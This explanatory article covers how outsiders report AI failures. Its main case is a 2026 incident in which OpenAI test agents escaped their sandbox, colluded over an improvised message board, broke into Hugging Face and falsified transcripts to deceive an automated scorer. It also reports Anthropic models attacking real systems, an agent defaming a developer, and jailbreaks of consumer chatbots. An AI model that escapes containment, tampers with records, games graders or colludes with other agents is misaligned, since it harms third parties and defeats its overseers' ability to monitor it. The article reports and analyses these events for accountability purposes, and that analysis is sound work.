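# Third-party reporting of AI model failures and its role in industry transparency

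## What counts as a failure, a report and a third party

Third-party reporting of AI model failures occurs when people or organisations outside an AI company find that a model has behaved in a way it should not and tell the company, the authorities or the public. Developers, the companies that train the models, also publish accounts of their own models' failures. Outside accounts matter for transparency because developers hold most of the evidence about their models, including test results and records of what the models did.

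An event in July 2026 produced accounts of both kinds. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems, which host other people's AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were its own and that it had been testing their hacking skills at the time. Hugging Face was plainly a third party. It is harder to settle whether the event was a failure of the models, the test or both, partly because engineers, security researchers and regulators use the relevant words differently.

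### Flaws, hazards, incidents and failures

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for reporting problems in AI systems and defines four terms. A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A *hazard* or *vulnerability* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident; safety engineers tend to say "hazard", and security professionals tend to say "vulnerability" for threats to software. Flaw is the broadest term because it covers problems whether or not they involve a malicious actor or have already caused harm. Submitters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and the form sorts their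 reports by these answers.

A *model failure* is behaviour by a model or agent that breaks a safety, security or use policy, whether or not harm has followed. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon unless the request is framed as fiction. That weakness is a flaw from the day of release, even before anyone notices it. The model fails when a tester tries the fictional request and gets the instructions. An incident occurs if a customer gets the instructions and uses them.

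One failure does not prove a systematic flaw, because a language model's answers vary by chance and a single bad one may only reflect its known error rate. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a hacking competition in August 2024 where this caused some friction. The 495 participants filed 200 reports against OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the judges most often rejected a report because it gave another example of a known kind of failure. The judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a general weakness. They later stopped the smaller payments for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards by concealing their purpose) because participants could mass-produce them.

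McGregor and colleagues also explain that "vulnerability" fits such systems poorly because they can cause harm without being attacked. In two cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI-related harms, lawyers filed court briefs citing case law that a language model had made up, which harmed the lawyers, their clients and the court.

All of this assumes there is a policy for the model to break. The competition's organisers had to write down what OLMo was for before anyone could show that it fell short. Longpre and colleagues also count implicit policies, which allows reports on models whose developers have published little. But a developer can then dispute whether the policy ever existed, and they concede that deciding what is reportable involves normative choices about acceptable behaviour.

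### Agents, sandboxes and tests without safeguards

Many of the failures that drew attention in 2026 involved *agents*, language models that can write answers and also use tools to carry out actions. OpenAI's August technical report on the July event lists a command line, a browser and a package installer among its agents' tools. Developers test agents in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from the internet and the developer's other systems. They describe the results in a *system card*, a document released with the model that covers its tests and risks.

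Hacking tests often run with some safeguards switched off. A released model usually works behind classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. A test with the classifiers on would measure them as much as the model, and developers want to know the most that the underlying model can do so that they can decide what protection it needs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the Claude models under test ran without classifiers or monitoring but kept their built-in safety training. Anthropic, which develops Claude, accepts that testing this way is safe only if the containment holds. A failure in such a test is therefore stronger evidence about the model than about the product that customers use.

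### Model failure, misuse and mistakes in the set-up

In *misuse*, a person wants the harm and gets a model to help. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic said it had detected and stopped an espionage campaign that relied largely on AI (Fortune, 2025). A *set-up mistake* is made by whoever arranged the conditions in which the model ran. The organisers of the OLMo competition made one when they connected the model to its safety filter more permissively than they realised. A harmful request should have led to a guaranteed refusal, but it led only to a second prompt urging the model to refuse. Participants who got past the filter were therefore partly exposing the organisers' mistake.

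The three categories are easier to define than to apply, as Anthropic's changes of mind show. After the July event, the company reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found that Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that provided the test environment. In its July post, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but the post also contains evidence that the models' behaviour mattered. One model, Opus 4.7, recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real and carried on in all four relevant runs. A newer research model, given the same false instruction, stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

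By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* listed the causes as a failure of operational security and two alignment issues, meaning faults in the models' own dispositions: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. A fuller assessment by Anthropic again found two recurring alignment issues. OpenAI's view of the July break-in changed similarly. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first considered it a security matter and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

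Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, still blamed the configuration in November, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. His explanation deserves some weight because he was accepting fault on behalf of his own firm, though it also suits the developers who are the firm's clients. It explains how the models got out, but not why one stopped and another did not. The label "incident" does not settle whether the models themselves failed. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a malfunction of the models "due to misconfiguration of test environments", combining the two causes. It is an AI-generated entry in an online monitor and does not represent the organisation's official view.

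A single event can involve a model failure, misuse and a set-up mistake at once. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun researched Scott Shambaugh and published an article attacking his character after he rejected its code contribution to Matplotlib, a Python plotting library he helps maintain as a volunteer. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". If the operator's account is true, nobody ordered the attack, which makes it a model failure. The operator also negligently misused the agent by leaving it with instructions such as "Don't stand down", telling it to respond as it liked, and keeping it running for six days after the article appeared. The set-up mistake was letting the agent publish to a public blog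 without a human reading the posts first.

In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, which would make it deliberate misuse, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. He was the target of the attack and relied on public traces, because he had no record of the agent's activity beyond what it did on GitHub, the site where the code was hosted.

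### Reports and disclosures

A *report* is an account of a failure or flaw given to a chosen recipient, while a *disclosure* is given to the public. Hugging Face made both in July, reporting to law enforcement and disclosing on its blog. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations on 27 July, then made a public disclosure on 30 July.

Security engineers blur this distinction when they use "responsible disclosure" to mean a private report to the company that can fix a fault. OpenAI uses the phrase for its 6 July message to JFrog about a vulnerability that OpenAI's agents had exploited in Artifactory, a software tool JFrog makes. OpenAI first posted publicly about its agents' escape on 21 July, and it didn't name Artifactory in that post until an update a week later. The reason for the delay is that publicizing a vulnerability before it is fixed can help attackers.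 But a count of disclosures will miss any private report that is never made public.

### What each kind of third party can observe

A third party is anyone who reports on a model but neither built it nor works for its developer. The most useful way to sort third parties is by the evidence they can access.

*Hosting platforms and other affected parties* have their own logs, which can show, often in great detail, what happened, when, and to which systems. The logs seldom show which model or instructions were behind it. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics benchmark, ran into the same limit as Hugging Face when agents from an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's live website. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language summary of coverage by the security news site BleepingComputer,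 says that Epoch AI recorded 36,411 requests to a test address within three hours. Epoch AI had to take Trajectory Labs' word that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Logs also don't help an organisation that notices nothing in them. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected the intrusion.

*Evaluators*, organisations that test models or investigate their behaviour, work from test results and transcripts, which may include the model's written reasoning. This evidence distinguishes a model failure from a set-up mistake, and the developer decides how much of it an evaluator gets. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let it talk with employees who may share confidential information. Evaluators mostly lack information about how the model behaves with ordinary customers.

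*Government bodies* may be evaluators themselves. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. Anthropic notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a faulty sandbox cannot explain the behaviour. Other public bodies, such as the police in the Hugging Face case, depend on what people report to them and what they can legally demand.

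*Academics and independent researchers* can ask a released model the same question thousands of times, and can run models with published weights on their own machines. They are well placed to show that a flaw is systematic, provided they record every result. The OLMo competition logged every prompt and answer so that participants could not submit only the failures. These researchers normally cannot access unreleased models, such as the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

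*Users* see little beyond their own conversations with a model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a failure they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Someone harmed by another person's agent may not know even the name. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything the agent was doing either.

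*Journalists* work from documents and human sources. They can compare accounts and ask questions publicly, but they can't inspect a transcript unless someone gives it to them. When reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about the July break-in, he avoided the questions, saying the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026).

### Three cases to classify

For each of these events, the reader may ask whether a model failed, whether there was an incident, and who told whom.

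1. **The package.** In one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic found the event in its own transcripts.
2. **The telecoms break-in.** An unknown person used a prompt of 78,000 characters to disable the safeguards of DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model, and set it to attack a European telecoms provider and 13 affiliated firms. Anna Pham, founder of the non-profit Malbear Labs, came across the server during a routine check, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*.
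3. **The planted passwords.** HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent AI services nearly two million requests containing invented, traceable credentials. Strangers obtained some of them and tried to log in, as Techno-Science's *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt* describes. Dragos notified the providers and published its study on 19 November 2026.

The package incident had two causes, a set-up mistake and a model failure. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then reasoned its way out of that conclusion, and Anthropic concedes that its conduct fell short whatever it believed about its environment. The public learned of the incident from the developer, so this was a self-report. The PyPI team also received a private report.

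The telecoms break-in was misuse. Pham said that the agent had not gone rogue and had done what its operator set it up to do. The model also had a flaw, since a prompt was enough to stop it from refusing anything in more than 70 sessions. The third party that disclosed the break-in had unusually detailed evidence, because the attacker's server held the transcripts.

The planted passwords leaked through companies that host models or resell access to them, not through a model failure. Some of these companies passed on or kept data despite settings that ruled this out. *FLARE-AI* includes policy violations in its definition of an incident, so the leak counts as one even though the passwords were worthless. A researcher reported the leak to the providers and disclosed it publicly. He could monitor his own test accounts but could not always tell which intermediary had leaked the data.

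## The Hugging Face incident as told by the host, the developer and outside investigators

Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small team of outside investigators have each written a detailed account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI was running hacking tests from ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which agents must find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and on an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent. They got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of material about the tests.

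Hugging Face dates the activity to 9–13 July. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI attributed it to its own models on 21 July. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and the outside investigators published a 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The accounts agree on the broad course of events but differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face and whether the agents managed to falsify the records of what they did.

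### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company could tell from its log of the intruder's actions that software was doing the work, because thousands of actions came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It could also list the credentials the intruder had taken, and it found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. On 16 July it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

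Hugging Face could not identify the model from the log. It considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had disabled and an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) with no restrictions. Neither was right, and Hugging Face did not mention in its disclosure the possibility that a developer had lost control of a test.

The timeline of 27 July is much fuller. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. Hugging Face had by then reconstructed about 17,600 actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. Much of this detail came from the agents' logs. The agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to another company's customer and used it as their base, and Hugging Face's staff were lucky and quick enough to recover some of the logs from it while they were fighting the intrusion. They then matched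 those logs against Hugging Face's own.

The borrowed logs are also why Hugging Face dates the activity from 9 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian website noze, gives 3,779 actions for that day. But OpenAI's report puts the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July, so the first two days of the timeline mostly cover what the agents did before they got into Hugging Face's systems.

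Hugging Face concluded that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym. It inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test solutions. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". The inference was reasonable, but Hugging Face did not reach it alone. OpenAI had already given the same motive on 21 July and says it contributed to the timeline. Their agreement on the motive is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be.

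### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

OpenAI had most of what Hugging Face lacked: the models, the test set-up, the agents' written reasoning and its training records. In its August report, OpenAI traces the behaviour to May. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the tool that supplied agents with software packages, and failed. Four days later another agent used Artifactory to leave a note asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board.

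By 26 May agents were getting onto the internet, and around that time an internal team saw some of the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access. The same day, agents created a repository on Hugging Face using access tokens that its users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July break-in. Hugging Face did not mention the repository in its disclosure, and to the host its creation may have looked like ordinary account use.

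Two later warnings reached the staff who handle security incidents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic took Artifactory down, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

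Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The events of 27 June support the harsher account, since staff correctly identified what was happening and let it continue. In July they did act, but they treated the problem as a fault in one tool. OpenAI says that the leaders of its incident response did not know about the message board at the time or see why communication between agents mattered, although responders had come across the board a week earlier.

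OpenAI mentioned none of these warnings in its post of 21 July, which it labelled preliminary, or in the updates it added on 28 and 29 July. It first described them publicly on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison (2026) turned the talk into a written chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

OpenAI also revised the July post's description of the unreleased model, which it had first called a "pre-release model". A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report adds that on 19 July agents running on another unreleased model regained administrator access to Artifactory. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, but had different later training. The July statement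 was accurate because it concerned only Hugging Face, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that nothing related to the next release had misbehaved.

### Who discovered that the models were OpenAI's

On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The sentence immediately follows a description of the models running code on Hugging Face's servers, so it reads as though OpenAI detected this while it was happening. The sequence of events in the August report is less flattering to OpenAI.

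On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. (Willison lists this contact under 16 July, but OpenAI's written report gives a more specific date, and the order of events is the same either way.) On 19 July, at 12:03 Universal Time, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving Artifactory. Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days earlier. The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI says it had no sign at that point of a link to Hugging Face. Its responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests that evening.

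The link between the two companies' investigations emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI made a public disclosure the next day.

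OpenAI therefore noticed on its own that its agents were misbehaving, but it learned of their break-in at Hugging Face by talking to the company. On this account, the two inquiries ran in parallel until 20 July, and Hugging Face's public disclosure did not prompt OpenAI's inquiry. The responders would presumably have reported the stolen credentials even if Hugging Face had published nothing. This routine warning led to an attribution because Hugging Face had already investigated the break-in.

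The available accounts don't show whether the disclosure helped in a smaller way. OpenAI's staff knew by 17 July that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, which may have made them quicker to suspect their own models when the credentials turned up. OpenAI does not describe what the two companies told each other on 17 July, or when Hugging Face first noticed an OpenAI address in its evidence. If Hugging Face already had the address and had mentioned it that day, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the agents took over more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. No outsider has checked this sequence of events, because the outside investigation's terms excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident.

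Knowing whose model was responsible also changed how people judged the event. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the country's main law against hacking. He suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

### The terms of the outside investigation

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices. METR took no payment, in line with its standing policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by the investigators'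 estimate, for the analysis.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can show how an attack unfolded, but not what share of the agents took part. The investigators pointed out gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the main message board in the relevant week. Excluding duplicates, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in total, all including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board.

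They checked how complete their set of transcripts was by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. The result suggested that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They could not question the research model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

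The agreement limited the work to seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of ExploitGym contributed

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The day before the agreement, METR had published a post that listed all three among the subjects for such an investigation.

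OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version for OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, and the investigators replaced the rest with labelled paraphrases. OpenAI also withheld some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the research model. At the top of their report, the investigators state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. This gives readers some protection against undisclosed cuts, if they trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

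### How many agents, and what they wanted

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs that began on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them, all supposed to be working in isolation, used the message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face could count actions but had no good way to count the agents performing them, and the summary of its timeline had referred throughout to "the agent".

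Besides swapping tips, the agents assigned each other work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents the investigators sampled had received tasks traceable to it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Once the attack on Hugging Face began, it spread fast. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined. In their reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they tended to help other agents in general.

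The investigators contradict both companies on motive. They concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found another way to produce the correct answers, but they held back from using it because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, and the answers would have passed.

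OpenAI's report of the same day still describes the agents as looking for solutions. The investigators had better evidence than Hugging Face because they could read the agents' reasoning and messages, while Hugging Face had to infer the agents' purpose from the files they took. Those files could have helped the agents find solutions or learn about the scorer, and the investigators claim only that learning about the scorer was the primary purpose. The distinction matters because a developer can stop an agent from stealing answers by guarding them better, but this won't stop an agent that already has the answers from trying to deceive whoever checks its work.

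The two August reports agree that impossible tasks played a large part. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. It also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board.

OpenAI had credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack, but the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. The investigators found that a large share of the agents, including all eleven they identified as the attack's main coordinators, had stopped running by early on 12 July. They suspect that some outside process killed the agents but do not know what it was, so the decline may have had nothing to do with Hugging Face's defences. The host's own records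 fit this account, with the daily counts given by noze falling from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th.

### Falsified records and AI analysts

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they put considerable effort into falsifying them. Some succeeded on a small scale. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the recorded command differs from the one the agent ran. Every case the investigators found was an obvious test. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators could not rule out subtler falsification that they had missed, but they thought it unlikely because they would have expected to find some attempts between these crude tests and a perfect forgery. In the cases they found, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human readers.

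OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, but the investigators believed they had the same kind of transcript a scorer would have used. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not respond to this claim. OpenAI reviewed and commented on the investigators' text in advance, but its own report does not explain the difference.

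The copy of the message board may also be inaccurate. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained sweeping control of the system that hosted the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and they think major changes are unlikely. However, they had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

Three people could not read this much material in six days, since a single transcript often ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of this analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one of those agents used stolen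 credentials to submit a code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators never caught it lying to them, but they say they are not confident they would have noticed. Hugging Face had avoided this problem by accident. It first tried commercial models for its own analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a different developer that had played no part in the attack. A second reading by such a model would have been a useful check on the investigators' results. Their broad counts deserve more confidence than their individual anecdotes, because the counts rest on simple searches and sampling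 as well as on AI judgement.

### What only OpenAI could report

The investigators gave the public a count of the agents, an account of how they organised themselves, and an interpretation of their motives by people outside OpenAI. OpenAI says that their work informed its own analysis. Its report also covers things the investigators could not examine, above all the training of the research model. OpenAI reviewed that training and found that cheating had become more common as it progressed. In one example, an agent told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to access it, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Agents also learned in training to communicate through channels that OpenAI had not provided, and over one training run the more serious kinds of unauthorised message became much more frequent.

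This is the best available explanation of where the behaviour came from, and OpenAI had little reason to invent it because it reflects badly on the company's training. But it rests on OpenAI's review of its own records. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but those advisers were also assisting its lawyers.

Some of OpenAI's claims reflect better on the company and warrant more caution. It says the instructions and software surrounding its commercial products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The investigators thought the classifiers in released products would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but the terms did not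 let them assess this.

### Objections to the investigators' terms

When the investigators' report came out, critics complained online that the team was far too small and its remit far too narrow. They asked why nobody from outside had examined the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which looked at least as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face. They also objected to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst and to the lack of access to the main model. One argued that a report should not be called independent if its subject can redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back, and wanted AI companies to allow the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data, and that a limited outside report was much better than none.

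The investigators had already published most of the facts behind these complaints, including the restricted dates, the missing model and the unreliable analysts. They also admitted being aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been blunter if OpenAI had had no say over future access.

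Each later visit gave the investigators more to work with, and the published report contradicts OpenAI on the agents' motive and on the falsified transcripts, even though OpenAI had the right to remove the non-public material on which both findings depended. This counts against some critics' suspicion that OpenAI had designed the terms to hide embarrassing facts. The limits on scope are a more serious problem than the redactions. The investigators could correct OpenAI only on the questions it had agreed to let them ask, and those did not include why its staff let the test continue on 27 June or how the company realised, more than three weeks later, that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

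## What evaluators can establish by testing a model

The outside investigators at OpenAI had to work from the records of agents that had already stopped running. An evaluator with access to a working model can repeat a test and count how often the model misbehaves. One failure is enough to show that a model can do something it should not, but estimating how often it does so takes many runs. Comparing models, or making claims about the product that customers use, takes much more care.

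### From an observation to a finding

An evaluator must first identify the exact model being tested and the settings used. A name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" is not specific enough. When METR (2026) evaluated that model in June, OpenAI supplied both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer restrictions. The settings include the *harness*, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and chances to try again, and the budget of tokens (words or fragments of words). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations published in May, cites hacking tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million.

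The evaluator then decides what will count as a failure, repeats the test, and reports how many of the runs failed. The total number of runs matters because the same alarming transcript could come from a model that failed three times in five runs or three times in five thousand.

Evaluators also have to read the transcripts, because a score doesn't show whether a model passed by cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, has collected examples. In one, Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models searching the web for the answers to test questions. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of the tests, their performance fell by about 15%. In another, agents assigned to fix bugs in a program found information about later versions of it in the project's history.

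A faulty test can mislead in the other direction by provoking the behaviour that the evaluator then reports. Files may be missing, or the task may have no legitimate solution, as with many of the ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's agents faced in July. The best check is to correct the fault and run the test again. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic deliberately built impossible versions of common tests. According to NIST, some leading models cheated on these in most cases, and the more capable models generally cheated more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the wider evidence on capability and cheating as mixed.

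Finally, the evaluator has to explain how the test differed from ordinary use. The usual differences are in the safeguards, the tools, the difficulty of the task, and how hard the evaluator tried to make the model fail.

### Showing that a failure is possible

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026 without telling their developers, and released the results on 18 November. According to MeriTalk (2026), investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four led to refusals, deleted information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

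GAO checked the resulting plans through research, expert advice and site visits and judged them largely viable, though they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event.

These were consumer products with their safeguards on, so the finding applies to what the public could use that spring. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. But FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test, per* (2026) explains that GAO ran only four tests, one for each platform. A platform that failed under one such effort in ten would still have had a 10% chance of failing its only test. The four results together are stronger evidence, because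 if each platform had had an even chance of holding out, all four would have failed only about one time in sixteen. Each test was a long effort by trained investigators, so the results do not indicate how often a single harmful request succeeds.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms. Anthropic also asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary web search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. The tests are still evidence that the safeguards failed, but they leave a large gap in the evidence about how dangerous those failures were.

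OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details in the plans came from ChatGPT, since the investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. It then sent the requests behind 325 of the responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this, and repeating old requests is an easier test than the original one because no investigator is there to try a different approach after a refusal. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it had since strengthened its safeguards.

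GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which platform had produced which plan, so that nobody could use the report as a guide. As a result, outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO also had limited information about the safeguards. Two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the investigators could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

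### Estimating how often a failure happens

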